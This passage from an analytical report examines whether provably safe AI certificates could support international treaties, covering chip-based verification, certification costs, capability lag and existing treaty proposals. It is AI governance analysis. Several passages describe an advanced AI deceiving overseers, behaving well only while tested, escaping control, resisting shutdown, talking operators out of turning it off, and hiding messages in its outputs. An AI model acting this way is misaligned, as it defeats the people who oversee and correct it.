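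Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor itself. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs could each build one to the same specification, and the AI chip would lock if the two processors' outputs ever differed. Mathematical proof could also help, since Aarne and Petrie consider the processor's software and logical design well suited to formal verification. They name seL4 among the open-source projects that might contribute. The physical enclosure is much less suited to verification of this kind, so they think states may have to design it together from the beginning.

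Seals that reveal tampering are enough for ordinary verification, since the other states can respond once they discover it. But if a treaty relies on a chip to keep refusing forbidden programs, the enclosure has to disable the chip before an intruder can reach it. Military equipment is particularly difficult because, as Petrie and colleagues note, a state might let inspectors verify the chip in a drone and then swap it when a war begins.

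Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the technology to all leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier development. If manufacturers started serious work in January 2027, the change would be complete 3.7 to 7.9 years later, between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding parts to existing servers could take only two to four years if it proved straightforward. One candidate is the component that connects each server to the network, because data centres can already replace it with another maker's.

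They estimate that a major research effort would cost $10 million to $100 million, which is small compared with the price of the chips. They suggest, as a rough guide, that data centre operators would tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. Existing work is much more modest. One early prototype measures a chip's power use in detail, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on signed records of how a model was trained.

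### How ready the other methods are

Inspectors could also check a system without relying on its chips. They could keep a sealed copy of the certified controller, record a random sample of the commands that reach the power stations, and compare them with what their copy produces from the same inputs. If state A used a different controller for 1% of its decisions, and its commands in those cases were noticeably different, a sample of 500 commands would reveal the substitution more than 99% of the time. But a substitute that behaved differently only in response to a rare trigger would probably pass, as it would in any behavioural test. For a system as small as a grid controller, inspectors might rerun every decision, although they would discover a substitution only after it had happened.

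Baker and colleagues describe a general version of this method, along with meters that show whether a data centre uses more power than its declared work requires, and devices that read the traffic between chips. They conclude from published research and 18 interviews with experts that a determined state could probably circumvent both the chip-based methods and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying are the methods closest to being ready, and they need little new technology.

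*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, addresses the same problem at the level of whole agreements. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. They assume unfavourable technical and political conditions to make their conclusions more robust. Harack (2026) has since argued in *AI Verification*, an article for the website Lawfare, that new verification tools could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

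Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI rules into four tasks, and a safety proof helps directly with only one of them:

| What inspectors have to establish | What a safety proof contributes | What else they need |
|---|---|---|
| The declared system is the one that ran | Nothing | Attestation, or a rerun of sampled work |
| The declared system obeys the rules | A guarantee, if its premises hold | Agreement on the premises |
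| Known data centres do no undeclared work | Nothing | Chip logs, network devices or power meters |
| There are no hidden data centres | Nothing | Chip tracking, whistleblowers and intelligence |

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it. If they would catch a false certificate 99.9% of the time but find a hidden data centre only half the time, the state will build the data centre, and a more certain proof would not raise its roughly 50% chance of being caught.

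### Systems that nobody submits

Inspections of declared sites can miss undeclared ones, as nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq. During the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected the nuclear facilities that Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared sites. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one as a possible guide for AI.

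Advanced chips are the most promising thing to track because very few factories can make them. Aarne and Petrie propose registering those factories, the powerful chips they produce and the data centres that house the chips. Inspectors would follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This works best for new chips. States would also have to trace the millions already in use, and a country with its own chip industry could secretly make more. Satellites can help find large data centres by their buildings or heat, but Baker and colleagues consider satellites only a supplement, since a state could hide a data centre underground or spread the work over many small sites.

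Staff are harder to hide, and any of them could report a violation. OpenAI publicly credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94%. For a carefully chosen team of 20, it would be only 18%. Both figures assume that people decide independently, which they don't when they fear the same secret police. Baker and colleagues warn that AI could reduce the number of staff a project needs, which would make staff reports a weaker check as the systems became more powerful.

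No form of chip tracking will find every small system. Petrie and colleagues accept that their guarantees could govern only the most compute-intensive AI, since some chips will always be outside the scheme. Better chips and more efficient algorithms also keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that any regime could block a particular capability for ever. They see its role as controlling the frontier long enough to prepare defences.

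The need to find undeclared systems depends on what the certificate is for. A verified firewall protects a power grid even if someone is training an undeclared model elsewhere, so a state could benefit from certifying its own infrastructure without any international monitoring of chips. A rule that every DNA synthesiser must reject dangerous sequences depends on finding unregistered machines, but inspectors would look for them through the suppliers of synthesisers and of the chemicals the machines use.

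A ban on uncertified frontier AI depends almost entirely on monitoring hardware. States could enforce a limit on training by monitoring chips, even without proofs of safety. With proofs alone, they would know only that the systems their rivals chose to submit were safe.

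## Could certified systems keep up with uncertified frontier systems?

If certified AI systems arrive much later than uncertified ones, or can do much less, a treaty that requires certificates will give every party a reason to leave it. Certified systems could probably keep up on bounded engineering tasks such as running a power grid, where they would mostly compete with human operators and conventional software. They can't yet compete as general assistants, because nobody knows how to certify one. A developer that gave up uncertified AI in its own research would probably fall further behind every year. A treaty could remove uncertified frontier systems from the competition, but each party would still be tempted to build one in secret.

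### The safety tax

A safety tax is the extra cost, delay or lost capability that a safety measure imposes on a developer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a high tax gives developers an incentive to cut corners. Thorough testing is expensive, and developers presumably have to repeat it for each new system. They argue that most of the cost of proof could be spread over many systems, because once researchers have satisfactory specifications and verification tools that work at scale, checking one more system should cost much less.

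Suppose the specification and tools cost £100 million and each certificate then costs £1 million, while testing costs £5 million per system. With ten systems, proof costs £11 million per system, more than twice as much as testing. The costs are equal at 25 systems, and with 1,000 systems proof costs £1.1 million per system.

The argument therefore works best for products that come in many similar versions, such as DNA synthesisers. It is weaker for frontier models, because developers release only a few each year and each differs from the last. Even a second project of the same kind can take a lot of work. For example, seL4's developers expected another kernel to need about a third as much effort as the first. Some work must also be repeated whenever a system moves to a new place. Engineers who had modelled the British grid would have to write and audit a new model for the French one.

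AI that writes proofs should reduce the work each certificate requires. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If that is right, AI can make proofs much easier both to find and to check. But a general assistant would still lack a specification to certify it against.

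In the Future of Life Institute's *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview recorded in 2024, Dalrymple thought the biggest of the other burdens would probably be the change in business model. A company could no longer serve everybody with one product on the web, and would need many more user interfaces, verification systems and even new institutions. He expected the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, to stay much the same. The later stage, which shapes the model's behaviour, might be more cost-effective than it is now, because a formal verifier can judge as many attempts as the computers can produce, while human feedback takes people's time.

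Dalrymple acknowledged that a rival could use the same feedback to make a model more capable and then skip the safety measures. If frontier companies train their models with the tools ARIA plans to open-source, certified and uncertified systems would both improve, and the gap between them would not close.

### Bounded engineering tasks

Dalrymple's examples of suitable work include deciding when to charge and discharge the batteries on a power grid, and running the bioreactors that make monoclonal antibodies. These antibodies are useful against many diseases but expensive, partly because biologists with doctorates have to supervise production. Dalrymple hoped each application of this kind would eventually be worth about £1 billion a year.

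Buyers in these industries often would not install an uncertified AI system, so their alternative to a certified one is no AI system. Suppose an uncertified controller could save a grid operator £1 billion a year, while a certified one would save £800 million because it keeps more capacity in reserve. An operator who doesn't trust uncertified AI with these decisions is choosing between saving £800 million and saving nothing. Certification costs an operator £200 million a year in forgone savings only if it would otherwise have installed the uncertified controller.

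In aviation, for example, Airbus used to compile flight-control software without the usual optimisations, so that engineers could trace the machine code back to the original program. The verified compiler CompCert could optimise the code because its proof gave engineers another reason to trust the result. In tests published in 2012, it produced faster code than the compiler Airbus was using. A standard optimising compiler would have produced even faster code, but Airbus could not use one for flight-control software.

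Comparisons between verified and unverified systems exist mainly for conventional software. They show that verification need not make a program much slower, but they do not show how much performance a neural controller would lose if its developer had to make it easy to verify.

Delay also usually matters less for bounded tasks, because extra ability can add only so much. If a certified controller already captures 95% of the possible savings on a grid, a far more capable system can add only the other 5%. The search for new battery materials has no obvious limit of this kind, so a year's delay there could mean missing much larger gains.

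### General assistants

There appear to be no certified general assistants to compare with uncertified ones. Dalrymple said in the interview that his approach would not produce drop-in remote workers, meaning AI systems that could take over an office job without special preparation. He thought only a minority of economically valuable work could be defined precisely enough, or would be worth defining.

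A general-purpose agent could still take the actions that a gatekeeper can certify. But the gatekeeper would refuse all others, including safe ones, and wrongly refusing safe actions does the most harm on long tasks. Suppose a task takes 500 actions, the gatekeeper wrongly refuses one action in 1,000, and a single refusal ends the task. If the refusals are independent, the agent completes about 61% of the tasks it would otherwise finish. If the gatekeeper wrongly refuses one action in 100, the agent completes fewer than 1%. An agent that can find another route will do better, but each time the length of a task doubles, the gatekeeper has to roughly halve its rate of wrong refusals to keep the completion rate the same.

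Rewriting a language model as verified code, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, might avoid these refusals but lose some of the model's ability. Nobody can say how much ability would be lost until somebody converts a capable model and tests the result.

Dalrymple compared his approach with what companies had said they would do if a model became capable of carrying out cyberattacks or AI research on its own; he did not propose replacing today's chatbots. As he understood their safety policies, most companies did not know what safeguards they would apply at that point and would stop. Using the model only for problems with a verifiable answer would then earn more than leaving it unused. The comparison is sound only if the companies would stop, and a company that released the model anyway would have a far more versatile product.

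### The cost of a year's delay

The best-known measure of the pace of AI is the *time horizon*, which the non-profit METR estimates by giving AI agents tasks that human experts have also done. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as how long an expert takes on tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original chart showed the horizon doubling every four months.

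If certification takes twelve months, the frontier's horizon doubles three times in the meantime. When the certified system enters service, its horizon is therefore one eighth of the frontier's. If the best uncertified system can do tasks that take an expert 16 hours, the certified one can do tasks that take two. In general, a delay of *D* months leaves a fraction 2^(−*D*/*T*) of the frontier's horizon, where *T* is the doubling time in months:

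| Delay | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 13% |
| 12 months | 30% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 24 months | 9% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

The seven-month column is close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. The two-month column shows what would happen if the current pace doubled.

The calculation assumes that certification begins only once the system is finished, that it does not reduce the system's abilities, and that the trend continues. If the certified system then stays in service for a year, it will be two years old when a successor replaces it, and its horizon will be one sixty-fourth of the frontier's. The developer can reduce this gap by starting a new certification every few months instead of once a year. By the same formula, if rewriting a model as verified code halved its horizon, the loss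 would be equivalent to another four months of delay.

METR's measurements are more reliable for the doubling time than for any particular model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, which would put the certified system's share between about one tenth and one seventh. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

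METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that task suite, and the uncertainty is already large below that level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress, so METR could not have reliably distinguished a model of that strength from one a year behind it.

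An eightfold difference in horizon also may not always represent the same difference in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above half an hour, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, so an eightfold gap should represent roughly the same difference in difficulty throughout that range, at least for the kinds of task in the analysis.

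Those tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR says they are much cleaner than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on these tasks greatly overstate what AI can do inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports his view of the level of ability. By October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of under three hours on such work.

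The same figures also show that delay reduces how much real work agents can complete. In March the agents had completed only 23% of those tasks, so if the kinds of task had stayed the same, a company seven months behind would have completed half as many. However, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they gave to the agents as the models improved.

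The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, does not depend on human completion times. The iXBT article cites Epoch AI's estimate that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. A twelve-month delay would therefore leave a certified system 14 to 16 points behind. Nobody can convert those points directly into economic value, but they show that frontier systems improve substantially in a year.

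A certified system would also have to compete with models that anyone can download. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. If the lag is still similar, a system that took a year to certify would be about nine months behind models that are free to use, with roughly a fifth of their time horizon. Customers would then have to value the certificate enough to accept a weaker product.

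### Automated AI research

The delay calculation assumes that certified and uncertified developers progress at the same speed, which may not hold if AI does a growing share of AI research. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

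Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though METR considers that share very uncertain. On that estimate, a company that stopped using AI for research would advance at about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9, losing nearly nine months of progress, measured at the old rate, every year. If the horizon doubled every four months at the old rate, rivals' horizon would be about 4.5 times as long as the company's after one year and 20 times as long after two. This ratio would keep growing, unlike the constant ratio that results from a fixed certification delay.

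This is an extreme case, because some research assistance might be certifiable. It also depends on evidence that outsiders can't check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most useful. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much". METR cautions that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. The modest difference between OpenAI's 16.4 points a year and Epoch's 14 is much weaker evidence that progress has accelerated across the industry.

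People also still supply much of what AI cannot. OpenAI's researchers mostly credited humans with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, the results show that models continue to improve exponentially on tasks that a computer can score, but lag on those that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even so, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

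Certified systems gain little advantage from the uneven progress of uncertified AI. Uncertified AI improves fastest on tasks with a clear test of success, which are also the easiest to certify. It improves more slowly on tasks that require judgement, but this doesn't help certified systems because those tasks have no specification for them to meet.

In a survey, 101 OpenAI researchers said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep uncertified frontier coding agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but their answers suggest that a ban on such agents would meet strong resistance.

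Certified systems could do little to replace uncertified ones in AI research. A research agent often produces code or data for training another AI system, so proving its work safe would require a proof about that system. Dalrymple deliberately excluded this use, so the contained AI in his workflow would not help develop more powerful general models. A treaty that required certificates only for released systems would also let companies use uncertified models for their own research.

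### Military use

Armed forces can often afford certification but may not be able to wait for it. In the war in Ukraine, both sides have changed their drones' software and radio frequencies within weeks to get round each other's jamming. A certificate that took three months to renew would often cover an obsolete version. Checking each decision in real time avoids that wait but delays each decision slightly. An incoming missile travelling at 1,000 metres a second would come 100 metres closer during a check that took a tenth of a second.

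Losing some actions may be more serious. A drone whose gatekeeper switches to a cautious backup whenever it cannot prove that an action is safe would often switch in battle, where sensors fail and the enemy behaves unpredictably. An enemy who learned what activates the backup could trigger it. An uncertified drone would not have this weakness, but it would be more likely to attack the wrong target.

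These problems mainly affect certificates that cover what a weapon does to its surroundings. A proof that a drone accepts commands only from its own side protects the drone without restricting its operator. DARPA paid for proofs of this kind because they made its vehicles harder to hack. Certified military systems could therefore be more secure than uncertified ones, but slower and less free to act.

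### How a treaty changes the comparison

If a treaty bars uncertified systems above a certain level of capability, certified systems no longer have to match the fastest system anyone could build. They compete with each other and with the uncertified systems still legal below the threshold. A twelve-month certification delay then applies to everyone and gives no party an advantage. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect a legal requirement to attract investment, just as requiring Food and Drug Administration approval leads companies to pay for clinical trials. If that investment improved the tools for writing specifications and proofs, certified systems would become more useful.

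A state could still cheat, and its gain would equal the gap between what an uncertified system could do for it and what certified ones can do. Suppose two states each get 10 points if both comply. One of them could gain 8 more by secretly building an uncertified system, but expects to lose 5 because the system might cause a catastrophe. It would end up with 13, so it cheats. If better certified systems reduce the gap to 4 points, cheating would leave it with 9, so it does better to comply.

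The AI race between states is a prisoner's dilemma if each state gains by cheating whatever the other does. It resembles a stag hunt if each state prefers to cooperate when it trusts the other to do the same, but not otherwise. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Dalrymple hopes certified AI can turn the race into a stag hunt by supplying much of the economic benefit of AI and by letting states confirm that others are taking the same approach.

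Each state must also recognise the danger and know that the other does. If state A thinks state B doesn't recognise the risk, A will expect B to cheat and may decide to move first. In 2024 Dalrymple believed that the heads of the leading AI companies had this shared understanding, but that some other key decision-makers did not.

He told the Future of Life Institute that, with an ordinary economic discount rate of about 5% a year, a successful programme could make it rational for everyone to delay full superintelligence for about 12 years. Suppose, for simplicity, that superintelligence would bring the same benefit every year for ever, unless it caused a catastrophe that destroyed all of it. At a 5% discount rate, the first 12 years account for 44% of the total value. If waiting removed the risk entirely, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of catastrophe from going ahead now was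 above 44%.

Certified systems lower the level of risk at which waiting becomes worthwhile, because they provide some of the benefit in the meantime. Dalrymple gave the example of special-purpose systems that cover 15% of the economy. If these supplied 15% of the benefit, waiting would be worthwhile above a risk of 38%, and if they supplied half, above 22%. Certified systems with only a few uses therefore do little to justify a long pause for states that discount the future at this rate, unless those states already believe the risk is very high. A lower discount rate would make waiting much more attractive.

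The gain from cheating also depends on how quickly the other states discover it. If inspectors find a secret project after six months and the other states immediately begin their own, the cheater keeps a lead of about six months. With the horizon doubling every four months, its systems could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as its rivals' could. If AI had sped up research so that the horizon doubled every two months, the tasks would be eight times as long. Faster progress therefore makes secret violations more rewarding, even if inspections do not get worse.

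It could also shorten the time in which certified systems are useful. In the interview, Dalrymple expected a critical period in which AI would be too dangerous to deploy openly but still possible to contain. He thought it would span a million- to ten-million-fold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. At a tenfold increase each year, that would take six or seven years. If the increase came twice as fast, the period would last about three years, less than the 3.7 to 7.9 years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for making secure chips standard. States that wanted to rely on those chips would then have to start replacing their hardware before the period began.

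## Have any treaty proposals made proof of safety the condition for building advanced AI?

None of the main treaty proposals would require a mathematical proof of safety before a developer could build advanced AI. The closest proposal would require formal verification before companies could deploy the most capable systems, but it relies on national laws. The treaty drafts use outright bans or rely on experts who might accept a proof but would not insist on one. Dalrymple designed ARIA's programme in the hope that states would agree to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers, but he no longer expects them to.

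### Formal verification before deployment

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) sorts AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has one, because it is extremely good at a single task but neither general nor autonomous. OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, has two. A system with all three counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

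A system with one of the properties would need a safety audit, including red-teaming. For a system with two, the company would have to submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. An AGI would need formal verification that it meets specifications covering cybersecurity, controllability, robustness to malicious use and an off-switch that nobody can remove. The company would also have to prove that the system will never resist being turned off.

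Some of these properties are much easier to prove than others. Proving that a circuit cuts the power within a second of receiving a signed command would resemble the proofs about seL4, but proving that the AI system will never talk its operators out of sending the command would require a model of the operators. Nobody has a formal specification for robustness to malicious use. The institute expects AI to help by writing verifiable code that can replace neural networks, an approach that Tegmark, one of its founders, proposed with Omohundro. Until that works for a general-purpose system, the standard would in practice ban the deployment of AGI.

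The proposal would let a company train an AGI without a proof of safety, as long as its government approved a safety and security plan in advance. The company could then use the system for its own research, still without a proof, unless regulators counted that as deployment. The proposal would also cap systems at 10²⁷ calculations in training and 10²⁰ calculations a second in use. Nobody could train or deploy a system above either limit until states agreed to lift it, even if the developer had a proof.

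Although this is not a treaty, a company would need approval from the authorities of every country where people can use the system. If 30 countries required an audit, they would have to carry out 30 audits or trust one another's. With a formal proof, each country could run its own checker on the same file, though they would all still have to agree on the specification and the world model. But a government could require approval only for systems that reach its own market, so it could not demand a proof for a rival's military AI.

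Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also co-founded the institute, sets a broader condition in his essay *Keep The Future Human* (2025). He writes that nobody should build systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy "until we can guarantee they are secure". When discussing less dangerous systems in the chapter *Engineering the future*, he defines a guarantee as a probability that something will happen, together with a reason to believe that number.

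The grid certificate would satisfy this definition, but so might an engineer's estimate based on records of past failures. Aguirre notes that other industries already publish such figures in *safety cases*, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough. He calls formal proof a very ambitious approach that works today only for quite short programs and simple properties, but he thinks it may be one of the few methods strong enough to withstand growing pressure to build AGI. Negotiators who adopted his condition would therefore have to decide which reasons are good enough, and most of the disagreement would be over that decision.

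### Safety cases and expert judgement

In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a treaty that would leave the choice of evidence to experts. National AI safety institutes would set a threshold for training compute and test every model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes were not convinced that a model's risk was acceptable, the signatory states would have to ensure that its development paused. The institutes could also demand a safety case showing that risks stay below quantified levels. Scholefield and colleagues mention formal proofs only as evidence that safety cases might include in the longer term.

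They take their example of a quantified level from the American nuclear regulator, which aims to keep the risk of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. The Future of Life Institute also cites nuclear power, but puts the limit for a meltdown at one in a million per year. With 100 reactors, the first limit would allow about one accident a century and the second about one every 10,000 years. For AI, nobody has yet defined the accident that such a limit would cover or agreed on the number.

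The proposed treaty also depends on evaluations, which Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's institute as saying cannot currently serve as certification. They also report that an institute may be able to run the most revealing tests only on models from its own country, so the institutes would have to accept one another's results. American officials would then have to rely on Chinese testers, and Chinese officials on American ones. A proof that anyone can check would be most valuable in this situation. But Scholefield and colleagues wanted measures that states could adopt immediately, and nobody can yet supply such a proof for a frontier model.

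In 2023, Trager and others proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states rather than AI systems. To be certified, a state would have to comply with international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. This would give governments a strong commercial reason to join. But inspectors would judge how well a state regulates its companies, so a state could pass even if its regulator approved a dangerous system by mistake.

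Scientists from rival countries have come closer to asking for proof. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, which listed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. The signatories wanted developers to demonstrate that their systems would not cross these lines. They gave rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how to do this, so a developer with convincing test results would not need a proof.

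The group's later statements are less specific about proof. In Venice in September 2024, participants called for a high-confidence safety case before developers deploy models whose capabilities exceed set thresholds. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for red lines that states can verify. The Singapore Consensus of May 2025, written by Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and other scientists from several countries, lists verification among its research priorities without setting any condition for building AI. None of these documents binds a government, but the Beijing statement at least shows that prominent scientists on both sides regard proof as acceptable evidence.

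### Bans and the way back

Bengio and Russell have also supported a rule under which a certificate would make no difference. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) discusses AI agents that plan far ahead to reach a goal. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and tests are unlikely to reveal this if the agent is capable enough. For example, an agent that expects its developers to shut it down if it misbehaves has a reason to behave well until the test is over.

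Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. Their core proposal makes no exception for an agent with a proof of safety. Bengio and Russell co-wrote both this article, published in April 2024, and "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which appeared a month later. The two positions are compatible, because a state could ban agents that nobody can safely test and still allow narrower systems that have certificates.

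The most detailed draft of a ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It defines superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Article I bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence by any means, and from permitting activities that materially advance towards it.

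Under the proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. People could keep using existing models like it, but nobody could train another on that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

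Scher and colleagues would also restrict some research, because better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. After five years at that pace, a training run of about 4 × 10²¹ calculations would match one of 10²⁴ today but be too small to need monitoring.

They also argue that a halt is better than a system of licences because nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Requiring proof does not remove this objection, because a proof checker cannot supply the missing specification of what an aligned system must do.

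The agreement does offer a way back to development. In the preamble of the draft agreement, the parties undertake to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", and Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. That could take decades. The details are open to debate, but they suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

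- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls limit misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

World leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. Proof of safety is not among the conditions, though it could help bring about the scientific consensus. Without a proof, states that wanted to resume development and states that wanted to wait could each cite scientists who agreed with them about whether the methods were ready. A proof would at least narrow the dispute to whether its premises are true.

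The limits would restrict some guaranteed-safe designs more than others. A neural controller for a power grid should be small enough to train legally, and the draft allows safe, specialised uses of AI. Bengio's Scientist AI would be harder to build under the limits, because a guardrail for frontier models has to be about as capable as they are. Training one from scratch would probably exceed 10²⁴ calculations, so Bengio would need an exemption.

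In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short call for a ban, which tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. According to Scher and colleagues, the signatories want nobody to build superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. A proof of safety that convinced scientists would therefore not be enough to lift the ban without strong public support.

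| Proposal | What it would stop | Evidence that would lift the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Deployment of AGI | Formal verification, certified by national authorities |
| Aguirre's essay | Building highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems | A guarantee, which need not be a proof |
| Beijing statement | Systems that might cross agreed red lines | A convincing demonstration, such as tests, quantitative guarantees or proofs |
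| Scholefield and colleagues | Development above a computing threshold if the risk is unacceptable | The judgement of safety institutes, perhaps with a quantified safety case |
| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10²⁴ calculations and research towards superintelligence | Possibly a research record and expert consensus |
| Superintelligence statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
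| Cohen and colleagues | Building highly capable long-term planning agents | None in the core proposal |

### Why Dalrymple gave up on a slowdown

ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international consensus on this "has become less likely", and turns instead to making society more resilient. A country can strengthen its own software and infrastructure without waiting for a rival to agree. She still wants proofs to be useful between organisations that don't fully trust one another, for example when a regulator assesses a company's safety case, but she points out that a proof is worth little unless those who receive it are willing to act on it. ARIA says it believes in the programme's vision as strongly as before.

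Dalrymple, who stepped down as director in spring 2026, gave his own reasons in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said all his work from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that researchers would develop a safe method for using AI, and that international coordination would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used it or an equivalent. He no longer thinks this is politically feasible.

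One reason is China's effort to end its dependence on ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Reuters reported on the project in late 2025. Dalrymple argues that it doesn't have to succeed to change the incentives, because China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will. A government that expects its own supply of chips has less to gain from an agreement to slow down. Independent factories would also make it harder for inspectors to track chips.

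He also said that if everyone believed the chance of catastrophe was 50% or more, it would be very easy to agree not to build the dangerous systems. But that belief is not widely shared, and he thinks estimates of the risk have been falling since about 2024. He thinks existing alignment methods are working well enough that a government now has less to fear from its own AI than from a rival that secretly breaks an agreement.

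Suppose a state thinks losing control of its own AI would be as bad as losing the race to a rival that cheats on an agreement. If it puts the risk of losing control at 50%, an agreement that removes that risk is worth signing even with a 40% chance that a rival cheats and wins. If it puts the risk of losing control at 5%, the chance that a rival cheats and wins must be below 5% for the agreement to be worth signing. A safety certificate does little to reduce that chance, since a rival that cheats would not submit its secret system for certification.

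In 2022 Dalrymple predicted that his original plan would take five to ten years, so it would be ready between 2027 and 2032. He now says it would have had to be finished already to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

Dalrymple still thinks that, given enough time, people could use the method to contain a superintelligent system for at least 20 or 30 years and safely give it problems with a unique answer. To design a protective mask, for example, they might have to rank 50 criteria, including some they don't care about, so that only one design is best and the system has no freedom to hide a message in it. He estimates that tasks which could be specified this way generate 5–12% of GDP. If those tasks supplied the same share of superintelligence's benefits, the calculation in the previous section would justify a 12-year wait only when the risk of going ahead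 was above about 39–42%. He now puts the risk of doom at about 5%.

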